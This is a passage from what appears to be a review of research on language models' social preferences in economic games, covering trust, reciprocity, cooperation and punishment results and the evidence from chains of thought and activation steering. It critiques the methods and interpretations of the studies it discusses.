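| 12 | 0 | 48 | 24 | 50% |

In a trust game, an inequality-averse receiver returns a larger share when the sender sends more, which looks just like a reward for trust. To test for reciprocity, a researcher could give the players the same unequal points without any sending beforehand. A purely inequality-averse receiver would still give the other player as much, while a purely reciprocal one would give nothing.

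*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the findings are mainly of historical interest. Without a persona, all three chatbots sent and returned points. In one-shot games, they sent about as much as people, but they differed more from people in what they returned and in games with several rounds. With no persona or an unselfish one, ChatGPT-4 showed the most trust and reciprocity, exceeding the human level. With selfish personas, all three fell below the human level but still exchanged some points.

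Theory predicts that players in a trust game will send and return more when they expect further rounds. ChatGPT-4 and Claude fit this prediction, but Bard did not. The chatbots' reactions to a partner's earlier moves mostly looked random. This makes "reciprocity" a problematic label, since a player who returns a lot on average regardless of what the partner did is generous rather than reciprocal.

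The procedure makes even the averages hard to interpret. Ou and colleagues had each chatbot play 30 one-shot games against itself in a single request. It wrote both players' moves, so the sender took no risk with a stranger, and earlier games in the reply could influence later ones. The human benchmark was also narrow because it came from 82 women in an experiment on testosterone.

### Rewarding and punishing past acts

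In the scripted histories that Leng and Yuan use, person A has already helped or harmed either the model or a third person. The model then makes the last choice of the game, so there is no later round in which kindness could pay off. The reciprocity score is a difference between two probabilities:

reciprocity = P(model helps A, given that A helped) − P(model helps A, given that A harmed)

A model that helps 70 percent of the time after a helpful act and 50 percent after a harmful one has a reciprocity score of 20 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. It could get this score by rewarding kindness, punishing harm or both. Presenting the same payoffs without any history would provide a baseline to distinguish these cases.

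All of the eight models except Mistral 7B showed statistically significant reciprocity of both kinds. The two GPT models had the highest scores, while the differences in the LLaMA models and Mixtral 8x7B reached 20 points. The results held when Leng and Yuan raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8.

People usually respond more strongly to acts that affect them than to acts that affect others, but GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3 8B and Mixtral showed about as much indirect as direct reciprocity. Leng and Yuan suggest that training may have led the models to treat both kinds of act more neutrally. The simpler explanation is that the model has no stake in the first round. Losing money is very different for a person from reading about someone else's loss, while a model receives both as a line of text about payoffs.

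### Reciprocity or a response to the script

If a scripted history calls a partner "selfish" or "helpful", a model could produce a fitting reply from those words without considering the payoffs. The direct reciprocity prompt describes A's act only by its label and its payoffs, so a model that responds differently to help and harm must be using something other than moral vocabulary.

That something need not be reciprocity. Besides copying the digit of A's option, a model could be equalizing the two players' total payoffs. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

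| Option | Person A receives | The model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (round 1) | 400 | 600 |
| A2 (round 1) | 600 | 200 |
| B1 (round 2) | 600 | 400 |
| B2 (round 2) | 200 | 600 |

Choosing A1 helps the model and choosing A2 harms it, so a reciprocal model answers A1 with B1 and A2 with B2.

But these answers also equalize the totals. After A1 and B1, both players finish with 1,000 points, and after A2 and B2, both finish with 800. The totals are equal for every set of payoffs in the direct test because the second round mirrors the first. A model that adds up the two rounds and picks the equal total would therefore get a perfect reciprocity score, even though it has only a distributional preference and gives no weight to A's behavior itself.

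The indirect test provides some evidence against this explanation. In this test, A's first choice gives points to a third person, so returning the favor no longer equalizes the totals of A and the model. If equalizing fully explained the effect, the effect should have disappeared or become much weaker, but in several models it did not. Copying the digit could still produce similar scores in both tests if the options are numbered the same way.

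Besides reversing the labels, two changes would make the test more convincing. Using different payoffs in the second round would distinguish reciprocity from a preference for equal totals. Letting a coin toss determine A's move would keep the payoffs the same, but A would no longer deserve credit or blame, so a reciprocal player should respond less to A's move.

Leng and Yuan's business scenarios do contain words that signal conduct. In one, the model reads about favorable or negative content that an influencer posted about the brand, or about the influencer's reputation with other brands, and then sets the influencer's commission. GPT-4 raised the rate after good conduct and lowered it after bad conduct, and it reacted more strongly to a bad reputation with other brands than to negative posts about its own brand. LLaMA 3 70B raised the rate for influencers with a bad reputation with other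 brands.

GPT-4's cuts are weak evidence of punishment, because even a manager with no interest in reciprocity would pay less to an influencer with a poor reputation, who is a worse investment. The abstract task avoids both the loaded words and the business reasons for paying less, so it is the better test of reciprocity despite its mirrored payoffs.

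## Public goods games, prisoner's dilemmas and punishment

Players in public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas choose at the same time, rather than in turn as in ultimatum and trust games, so each has to guess what the others will do.

### Two games with the same conflict

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, use a public goods game in which four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps all 100 or puts them into a group project, which doubles the contributions and splits the result evenly among all four players, whether or not they contributed. A contributor therefore gets back half a point for each point they put in.

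| Other players who contribute | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from contributing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 250 | 200 |

In every row, a player who contributes loses 50 points and gives each of the other three players 50. Four selfish players therefore end up with 100 points each, although they would have 200 if they all contributed.

The prisoner's dilemma is the same conflict between two players. In Li and Shirado's version, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. Economists use four letters for the payoffs:

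- T (temptation) is 300, for keeping when the other player gives.
- R (reward) is 200, for each player when both give.
- P (punishment) is 100, for each player when both keep.
- S (the "sucker's payoff") is 0, for giving when the other player keeps.

Giving counts as cooperation and keeping as defection. Defecting earns a player 100 points more whatever the other player does.

### How much altruism cooperation requires

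Suppose a player's utility is their own payoff plus w times the other player's payoff, so that w measures altruism. Hashidate works out how large w has to be for the player to cooperate. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, as the player sees it, the minimum is

w = [(1 − q)(P − S) + q(T − R)] / [(1 − q)(T − P) + q(R − S)]

The numerator is what the player expects to lose by cooperating, and the denominator is what the other player can expect to gain from it.

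With Li and Shirado's payoffs, giving is worthwhile only if a player values the other player's points at least half as much as their own, because giving takes 100 points from the giver and brings the other player 200, whatever the other player does. In their public goods game, the minimum weight on each of the other players' points is one third.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, a player's choice depends on what she expects the other player to do as well as on how altruistic she is. Phelps and Russell used payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. If the game were played only once, a player who was sure the other would defect would need a w (the weight she puts on the other's payoff relative to her own) of at least 0.75 to cooperate. If she were sure the other would cooperate, 0.4 would be enough. With a w of 0.5, she would cooperate only if she thought the other player was at least two thirds likely to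 do the same. Two equally altruistic players could therefore make opposite choices because they had different expectations.

Expecting the other player to cooperate can raise w, the weight a player must put on the other's payoff to cooperate. In one of Hashidate's examples, the payoffs are 10, 5, 1 and 0. A player who expects defection needs a w of only 0.11, because by cooperating they give up 1 point and the other player gains 9. A player who expects cooperation needs a w of 1, because they give up 5 points and the other player gains 5.

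Human cooperation also varies a lot with the payoffs. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent when the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 6 and the other payoffs stayed the same. This increase is not good evidence that people had become more altruistic.

Even with Li and Shirado's payoffs, an inequality-averse player's choice depends on what she believes the other player will do. A Fehr–Schmidt player whose α and β are both 0.6 gives half as a dictator. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, she gets a utility of 200 from cooperating and 300 − 0.6 × 300 = 120 from defecting. If the other player defects, she gets −0.6 × 300 = −180 from cooperating and 100 from defecting. She therefore cooperates only if she thinks the other player is at least 78 percent likely to cooperate.

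Selfish players can cooperate too. If the game has several rounds, cooperating now may lead the other player to cooperate later. A player may also misread the payoffs, for example by thinking that defection earns less.

### Paying to punish

In Li and Shirado's second-party punishment game, each player first decides whether to give the other 50 points, which are doubled for the recipient. The prompt then specifies that the model gave and its partner did not, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from its partner.

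In the third-party version, the model and participants B and C each start with 100 points. B then takes points from C, so that B gains 30 and C loses 50. The model can again give up 6 points to remove 30 from B.

Researchers usually interpret second-party punishment as direct reciprocity and third-party punishment as indirect reciprocity, but both also reduce inequality. In the second-party game, punishing narrows the gap from 150 to 126 points, so a Fehr–Schmidt player punishes if α is above 0.25, regardless of how the partner got ahead. In the third-party game, the player punishes if 12α + 3β is above 6.

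### Six games, with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado wanted to know whether step-by-step reasoning makes language models less cooperative. Their title comes from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, which found that people who decided faster contributed more in a public goods game. The study concluded that people are generous by intuition and selfish on reflection, but researchers still debate this.

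Li and Shirado first gave GPT-4o the public goods game, 100 times per condition. It contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly. When they required a chain of thought with a fixed number of steps, contributions fell by about 60 percent at five or six steps, and at 15 steps the model contributed in 33 percent of trials. Cooperation fell by 57.7 percent when they instead showed the model its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again.

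Some decline was likely, because a model that contributes 96 percent of the time can hardly contribute more. But if reasoning only added noise, the rate would not fall below 50 percent. GPT-4o's rate fell to 33 percent, so it preferred to keep the points. The reflection result is weaker evidence, because asking the model to answer again may imply that its first answer was wrong.

The main experiment compares four pairs of models in six games, with 100 trials per game. One model in each pair reasons at length before answering. The system prompt says only that the model is participating in a study and should read the instructions carefully. Each game prompt gives the rules and payoffs and says that everything else, including "trust level" and "future interaction", is uncertain, so the prompts don't rule out the hope of future gain, even in single-round games.

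The table shows the results for the three cooperation games. In each cell, the figure for the model without extended reasoning comes first.

| Models | Dictator gift (%) | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma (%) | Cooperation in public goods game (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
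| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four model families, as Li and Shirado conclude, but by very different amounts. The falls in the OpenAI and Gemini pairs were very large, while Claude still cooperated almost every time with extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without extended reasoning, so R1's cooperation rate could not be much lower.

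The Claude comparison is also the cleanest of the four, because it turns reasoning on and off within one model. The other pairs are separate models, and Li and Shirado have to assume that each pair shares much of its training. The GPT-4o experiment also uses a single model, and reasoning had a large effect there. How much reasoning reduces cooperation therefore seems to depend on the model.

Punishment shows no common pattern. In the ultimatum game, the measure of punishment is the smallest offer a model would accept.

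| Models | Minimum accepted offer (%) | Second-party punishment (%) | Third-party punishment (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |

With extended thinking, Claude also punished less in the second-party game and more in the other two. The fall in o1's minimum offer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.083).

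Inequality aversion explains only some of this. GPT-4o's minimum acceptable offer of 10 percent implies an α of 0.125, which is too low for second-party punishment, and it did seldom punish as the second party. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had similar minimums but punished nearly every time, which looks more like reciprocity. With an α of 0.125, third-party punishment would require a β of 1.5, which is above the permitted range, yet GPT-4o punished in 98 percent of third-party trials.

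The second-party and third-party results aren't comparable, so they don't show that GPT-4o weighs harm to others more heavily than harm to itself. In the third-party prompt B "takes" points from C, while in the second-party prompt the partner "didn't give", and taking is arguably worse than withholding. The second-party prompt also has o1 giving 50 points, which it may rarely do.

### Mixed groups

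Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. The groups ranged from four copies of GPT-4o to four copies of o1, with 100 runs for each mix. They did not tell the models the number of rounds in advance, but after each round they used the prompt to report the choices and tell the models that the same group would play again.

Groups of GPT-4o kept contributing almost every time, while groups of o1 contributed about 20 percent of the time. In groups with two of each, contributions started at 57.5 percent and ended below 50 percent. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, while o1 contributed more. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and shared in the contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

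Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for the all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for the all-o1 groups. These appear to be the extra points that the whole group created. They can't be one player's total payoff, because a player who never contributed would finish with at least 1,000 points. Each contribution adds 100 points, so a group can create at most 4,000 over ten rounds. If the figures are group totals, they correspond to contribution rates of 98 and 18.5 percent and are the cooperation result expressed in points.

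GPT-4o's decline is more informative. In this game, the cost of contributing and the benefit to others do not depend on what the others do, so a player with a fixed w would contribute either always or never. GPT-4o changed its behaviour when others kept their points, which could reflect reciprocity, inequality aversion or an attempt to influence later rounds.

### Did reasoning make the models selfish?

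One interpretation is that reasoning reveals self-interest. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback taught the models to give spontaneously, while reasoning methods come partly from programs that beat people at poker, a game in which one player's gain is another's loss. None of their experiments tests this possible explanation.

Another possibility is that reasoning leads a model to treat the prompt as a problem with a correct answer. The textbook solution to a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and a model that has learned to solve maths problems may look for that solution without placing any value on points. In one of Li and Shirado's examples, the last step of GPT-4o's chain of thought was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt never set that goal. (The text of a chain of thought is uncertain evidence of what produced an answer.)

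The dictator game helps here because the player doesn't have to predict anyone else's choice, and the textbook answer, giving nothing, is also the selfish one. o1 gave nothing in only 16 percent of trials and gave about half on average in the rest. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in 200 trials of the other two games, but as a dictator it gave away 28 percent, about as much as people do. It also paid to punish in all 100 third-party trials. This behaviour fits neither simple self-interest nor a rule of always giving the textbook answer.

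Simple altruism doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's choices either. Without extended reasoning, the model gave half as a dictator but cooperated in 3 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A dictator loses one point for every point the recipient gets, so a simple altruist gives only if w, the weight on the other player's payoff, is at least 1. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, a w of 0.5 is enough for cooperation, so anyone altruistic enough to give as a dictator should also cooperate.

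The inequality-averse player described earlier would behave this way if she expected the other player to defect. Reasoning may therefore have changed what the models predict others will do, while barely changing how they weigh others' payoffs. A weaker version of the problem-solving explanation also remains plausible, because the prisoner's dilemma has a famous solution and dividing 100 points looks less like a puzzle.

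Researchers could test these explanations by telling the model that the other player has already cooperated. If pessimism caused the low rates, cooperation should rise sharply, but if the model is looking for the payoff-maximising answer, it should still defect. Li and Shirado did not run this version, so their results are much stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than of its cause.

### Matching human cooperation across 121 games

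A single prisoner's dilemma gives one cooperation rate, which a model could match by chance. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people across 121 games. The human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, who played single rounds against random opponents for lottery tickets.

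R was always 10 and P was always 5. S ranged from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which produces four types of game:

| Game | Payoffs | What a selfish player does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmony game | S above 5, T below 10 | Cooperates |
| Stag hunt | S below 5, T below 10 | Cooperates if the other player is likely enough to |
| Snowdrift game | S above 5, T above 10 | Does the opposite of what the other player will probably do |
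| Prisoner's dilemma | S below 5, T above 10 | Defects |

Each type covers 25 games, and the other 21 lie on the boundaries.

The models were small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, and each played every game 20 times without a persona. The prompts randomly labeled the options A and B. Cera Palatsi and colleagues averaged the squared difference between each model's cooperation rate and the human rate across the games. The table adds the square root of this average, which is easier to interpret as a typical error, and a comparison with Nash equilibrium, in which each selfish player makes the best reply to the other.

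| Compared with people | Mean squared difference | Typical error (points) | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.031 | 18 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | 0.065 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Mistral | 0.091 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.096 | 31 | 0.78 |

Llama predicted people's behavior considerably better than the theory of selfish play did. Qwen's behavior was closer to Nash equilibrium than to people's behavior, with a correlation of 0.93. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have been trained on more game theory or reason better about the best strategy.

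When the researchers asked Llama for a one-word answer, its cooperation looked almost random across the games, unlike people's. Llama cooperated more in harmony games when they asked for a longer answer and used Qwen to extract the choice. The human pattern became clearer when they told Llama to compare the outcomes step by step, and clearer still when they used Qwen to reject answers with faulty logic. A one-word choice from a small model may therefore be a poor measure of how it weighs payoffs.

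Models also misread the game in some of the rejected and rewritten versions of the prompt. They sometimes defected to "beat" the other player in harmony games, where defecting hurt both players, or cooperated in the hope of influencing later rounds that did not exist. The final prompt states that there is only one round and that the difference between the players' points does not affect the prize.

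These fixes make the measure of fit harder to interpret. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose the wording of both the step-by-step prompt and the logic filter to maximise cooperation in the 21 games in the grid where S is at least as large as T. This was sensible because cooperation is the reasonable choice in those games. But people also cooperate at high rates there, so the researchers were tuning the method towards part of the result they wanted to match.

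The filter could also have affected the prisoner's dilemma results. Its instructions include six examples of good and bad reasoning. Only one involves a prisoner's dilemma, and it is an example of good reasoning in which the player compares their own payoffs and defects. The filter might therefore have rejected coherent answers in which the player cooperated out of concern for the other player. This may partly explain why Llama's average cooperation rate was 40 percent, compared with 48 percent for people.

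Even a close match with people wouldn't establish altruism. The original experimenters sorted the human players by the rules that best described their choices. Thirty percent were "envious" and cooperated only when S was at least as large as T, so that the other player could not get ahead. Only 17 percent were "trustful" and always cooperated. Llama cooperated most when S was at least as large as T, which fits the envious rule, and less when T was above R, where "optimists" defect. The same small Llama model gives away nearly half the money in the dictator game, far more than people do, so its lower cooperation rate here is weak evidence of selfishness.

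Cera Palatsi and colleagues also ran 320 games with payoffs outside the original grid and preregistered a test of Llama's predictions on people. That test will be more convincing than the existing match, because no human results from those games were available when they developed the method.

### Repeated games and assigned roles

When a game is repeated, even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play two-player games over a fixed number of rounds against each other, simple strategies and people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. According to the 2023 preprint, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after the other player defected once. It also failed to take turns in a game where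 both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

GPT-4's refusal to forgive looks like harsh reciprocity, but a selfish player would do the same if one defection convinced them that more would follow. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of GPT-4's social preferences.

Phelps and Russell created 450 simulated participants by combining 15 role prompts, such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader", with random variations in formatting and wording. Three versions of GPT-3.5 then played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against partners that always cooperated, always defected or copied the model's last move. The altruistic and cooperative roles cooperated most, followed by roles with no particular disposition, and the selfish and competitive roles cooperated least. The data convincingly supported only three of their ten hypotheses: that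 altruistic and cooperative roles would cooperate more than selfish and competitive ones, that altruistic and cooperative roles would respond to their partner's behaviour, and that cooperation would be higher in the repeated game than in the one-round dictator game.

The prompts told the models to make choices consistent with their role, so the differences show that GPT-3.5 followed the descriptions, but not that it worked out what each role would want from the payoffs. Against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the last move, a selfish player earns the most, $32, by cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the sixth. Defecting throughout earns $22. A model playing a shrewd businessperson should therefore cooperate often with this partner, and one that defects from the start has followed the word "selfish" even though doing so reduces its earnings.

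## What the model's stated reasons and internal activations show

Besides a language model's choices, researchers can study two kinds of evidence about its motives. They can have the model write out its reasons before it chooses, and if its weights are open, they can record and alter its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

### Coding the stated reasons

Leng and Yuan analyzed chains of thought much as a sociologist analyzes interview transcripts. They wrote a codebook that defines motives from research on social preferences and gives an example of each. The motives include self-interest, fairness, altruism, competition, social welfare and reciprocity. GPT-4o, which wasn't one of the eight models they tested, then labeled each sentence of the reasoning as "understanding" or as one of these motives.

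Leng and Yuan refined this procedure until the labels matched human coding, and a research assistant checked a random sample of 100 chains of thought. They don't report the rate of agreement for that check in the main text. The sample also averages only about three chains of thought for each combination of the eight models and four kinds of game.

Next, they trained a standard machine-learning classifier to predict each choice from the motives mentioned and the payoffs on the menu. They never split replies to the same payoffs between the training and test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing menus.

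| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Models above 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allocation choices | 83% (LLaMA 2 70B) | 98% (GPT-4) | 6 of 8 |
| Group identity | 79% (LLaMA 2 70B) | 97% (GPT-4) | 2 of 8 |
| Direct reciprocity | 75% (Mistral 7B) | 89% (LLaMA 3 70B) | 0 of 8 |
| Indirect reciprocity | 74% (GPT-3.5) | 92% (LLaMA 3 70B) | 1 of 8 |

Leng and Yuan write that the classifier's accuracy exceeds 90 percent for most games and models, but only nine of the 32 accuracy figures do. The bigger problem is that the classifier also receives the payoffs as input, and the main text doesn't report its accuracy with the payoffs alone. Suppose a model always takes the higher payoff for itself and chooses at random when its own payoffs are equal. Its own payoffs differ in 192 of the 240 menus, so a classifier without access to its reasoning could predict all of those choices and, on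 average, half of the other 48, or 90 percent overall.

Leng and Yuan asked GPT-4 to choose between the same two options 200 times at a temperature of 1. B1 gave the model 800 points and the other player 400, while B2 gave the model 600 and the other player 800. They turned each reply into a sequence of labels ending in a choice, then combined the sequences into a tree by merging those that began the same way. The probability of a path is the product of the proportions at each branch. The model tended to choose B1 when self-interest was the last motive before the choice, and B2 when the last motive was social welfare.

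The tree shows how varied the reasoning is, but some of its branches contain very few replies. In the version where both players belong to the same group, one branch that mentions cooperation has six replies, all for B2, and one that mentions self-interest has five, all for B1. The last sentence before an answer may also do little more than state that answer. If a model writes that B2 is better overall and then answers B2, the label for its reasoning adds almost no information beyond the choice itself.

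### Can the regression show cause and effect?

Leng and Yuan then estimate how much each motive matters with a regression:

P(helpful choice) = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + constant for the prompt

Each w is 1 if the reply mentions that motive and 0 if it doesn't, and each c is the resulting change in probability. Because every prompt has its own constant, the regression compares only replies to the same prompt. These are the main effects:

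- Mentioning social welfare raised the probability of the helpful choice by about 30 percentage points in the two GPT models and the two LLaMA 3 models.
- Mentioning self-interest lowered it by 15 to 25 points in the GPT models and by about 20 in LLaMA 3 70B and Mistral 7B.
- Mentioning competition lowered it by 21 to 25 points in three of the LLaMA models and Mistral 7B.
- In the direct reciprocity task, mentioning positive reciprocity raised it by 16 to 42 points in every model except GPT-4.

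The GPT-4 exception is odd because GPT-4's choices were among the most reciprocal. One likely reason is that GPT-4 mentions repaying kindness nearly every time it responds to a helpful act. Its replies to the same prompt would then vary too little in this respect for the regression to detect an effect. A small coefficient therefore doesn't mean that a motive is unimportant.

Leng and Yuan say that the relationship "can be considered causal" because, once the prompt is fixed, replies differ only through random sampling. They are partly right. Before the first word of the reasoning, the model's internal state is the same for every reply to a given prompt. If that state fully determined the choice, every reply would reach the same one, so some of the variation must come from the sampled words.

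But the sampling doesn't assign motives at random, as an experimenter would. An early sentence can influence both the motive mentioned later and the choice. Suppose half of the replies open by adding up the total payoffs. Of these, 90 percent mention social welfare and, independently, 90 percent choose the helpful option. In the other replies, both figures are 10 percent. The helpful option is then chosen in 82 percent of the replies that mention social welfare and 18 percent of the rest. The regression would show an effect of 64 points, even though mentioning social welfare had no effect.

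Researchers could remove this problem by stopping the reasoning partway, inserting a randomly chosen sentence about fairness, self-interest or something irrelevant, and letting the model continue. Using the same prompt each time isn't enough, because the replies still open differently. Leng and Yuan didn't run such an experiment, so their coefficients are associations that may be partly causal.

### Do chains of thought report the process behind the answer?

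A model's written reasoning can influence its choice and still explain that choice poorly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same idea as a path from prompt to answer that runs through the written steps when the reasoning is faithful. If the prompt instead affects the answer directly, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the steps may only correlate with the answer.

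A common test of whether a model's stated reasons are faithful is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mention relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time, although they are generally more faithful than models without reasoning training. In a game, a model could likewise respond to an incidental word in the instructions but explain its choice in terms of fairness.

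A model's activations may also encode its answer before it generates any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small Gemma and Qwen models on yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations just before the first word of reasoning and used the average difference between "yes" and "no" cases to predict the final answer. For questions about whether a social interaction was acceptable, this method ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 69 to 88 percent for logic problems. Reasoning generally improved accuracy on the logic problems but made little difference to the social questions.

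When Cox and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer, the models often changed their answers and invented support for the new ones. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed no more than 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading reasoning changed many more, including over half of every model's answers in a task about historical anachronisms, even though the models didn't need reasoning to answer. So if inserting a sentence about fairness changed a model's choice in a game, that would show that such a sentence can influence the model, but not that the model's own reasons normally determine what it chooses.

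Other evidence is more favorable to chains of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Reasoning can also affect a model's choices in games, since GPT-4o cooperated much less in Li and Shirado's public goods game when it was required to reason. But the motives stated in the reasoning could still differ from those behind the choice.

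*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for trusting the reasons that models give in the prisoner's dilemma. Models that wrote about their opponent's likely behavior cooperated less, and Gemini wrote about it much less often after a defection. According to the paper, after-the-fact justifications would not change so predictably. But the prompt includes the history of the game, so a defection could change both the next move and the justification without either causing the other.

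Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, created such a shared cause by adding an altruism vector to Qwen 2.5-7B's activations during games. They built the vector from altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas. With it added, the average dictator gift rose from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, and the word "kind" went from almost never appearing to appearing about once per reply. The vector caused both changes, but a researcher who saw only the replies might conclude that talk of kindness had caused the larger gifts.

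A model's words can also conflict with its choices. Sun and Zhang built a similar vector for forgiveness and applied it in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed the model. With stronger steering, the model talked more about rebuilding confidence and another model rated its replies as more forgiving, but the amounts it sent became less forgiving.

Results like these make a model's stated reasons weak evidence of its motives in a simple allocation task, which it can probably answer without working anything out. Stated reasons may be more informative in games that require several steps of calculation. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness give different results on the same data, so it is hard to say how much more informative they are.

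### What "generous" changes inside a model

Zhang and colleagues do not examine stated reasons, since their model replies with only a number. Changing "selfish" to "generous" in the prompt raises Llama-3.1-8B's average dictator gift by 27 percentage points, and they studied what this change does inside the model. They found the relevant activations in three steps.

1. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, in all 32 layers, and subtracted one set from the other: δ = h(generous) − h(selfish).
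2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognizable topic. Each feature has a direction d, and its score is δ · d, which measures how much of the difference lies in that direction.
3. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts that varied the sum, the wording or the adjectives, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept features that scored highly in all nine pairs, always with the same sign, and selected the top 2,048, or about 0.02 percent of the total.

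They then sorted these features by the other tasks that activated them. Of these, 327 were relatively more active in quick judgments, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and another 328 in problems with several steps, such as school mathematics.

To test whether the features affect the gift, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the "generous" prompt but replaced some feature values with those from the "selfish" one. Replacing the multistep features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the quick-judgment features lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing an equally large random set of unclassified features, as a control, lowered it by 0.6. The control shows that the larger effect doesn't come from disturbing just any of the selected features.

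Finally, they combined the differences in both groups of features into a steering vector f and added it to the activations under a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf

A positive α (alpha) moved gifts towards an equal split, and a negative α moved them towards zero. In the trust game, the same vector raised the average amount sent from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the endowment at α = 1 and lowered it to 2.8 percent at α = −1. Public goods contributions and ultimatum offers also rose and fell with α.

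It's less clear that the vector represents altruism. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept, whereas an altruist would accept low offers. Inequality aversion could explain the result, but so could a general tendency to favour half whenever the prompt is about dividing money.

Some of the features seem close to the answer itself. One most strongly promotes the tokens "split" and "50", and another promotes "zero" and "0". Zhang and colleagues checked that steering barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because each puzzle has one correct answer, and steering too weak to change that answer might still change how much the model gives.

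The dictator games in which each dollar given becomes $4 or 25 cents offer a better test, because equal payoffs require a gift of $20 in the first and $80 in the second, rather than $50. Zhang and colleagues report that positive steering increased gifts in both, but they don't compare the steered gifts with these amounts.

### A preference or a character?

The steering vector comes from the difference between two described characters, so adding it under a neutral prompt is somewhat like adding the word "generous" to the prompt. The same vector affects several games, which is good evidence that the model reuses some of its processing across them and that researchers can switch on a generous character without describing one. Cook and colleagues' fairness vector supports much the same conclusion.

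This doesn't establish that the model has a preference of its own. Negative steering lowered Llama's gift under the neutral prompt, but strong enough steering could do that regardless of what originally produced the gift. To attribute the original gift to a preference, researchers would need to show that the features are already active without a persona and that their natural variation predicts how much the model gives.

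Sun and Zhang measured how strongly Qwen's activations pointed in the altruistic direction without any steering. With no instruction about how to behave, the readings were about the same as when the prompt encouraged self-interest. Qwen may be self-interested by default, or the vector may measure only altruism, with selfishness represented in some other direction. Subtracting a large multiple of the vector raised offers in the dictator and ultimatum games, which gives some support to the second explanation. If the second explanation is right, a model's social preferences can't be measured as a point on a single line from selfish to altruistic.

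Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect than the vector for the model's own altruism on the model's predictions of what another player would give, so the two vectors are at least partly distinct. If this holds in larger models, researchers could help separate beliefs from preferences by raising the altruism a model expects from its partner, leaving its own altruism mostly unchanged, and testing whether it cooperates more in a prisoner's dilemma.

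## How results change with wording, option order and persona

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when irrelevant features of the task change. This is stricter than requiring the same answer when a prompt is repeated. Suppose a language model playing a game gives $50 in 99 of 100 replies to the same prompt. Its next reply will probably be $50 too, but replacing a word in the instructions with a synonym might lower the amount to $30, and repeating the original prompt would not reveal this.

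### Which changes should matter

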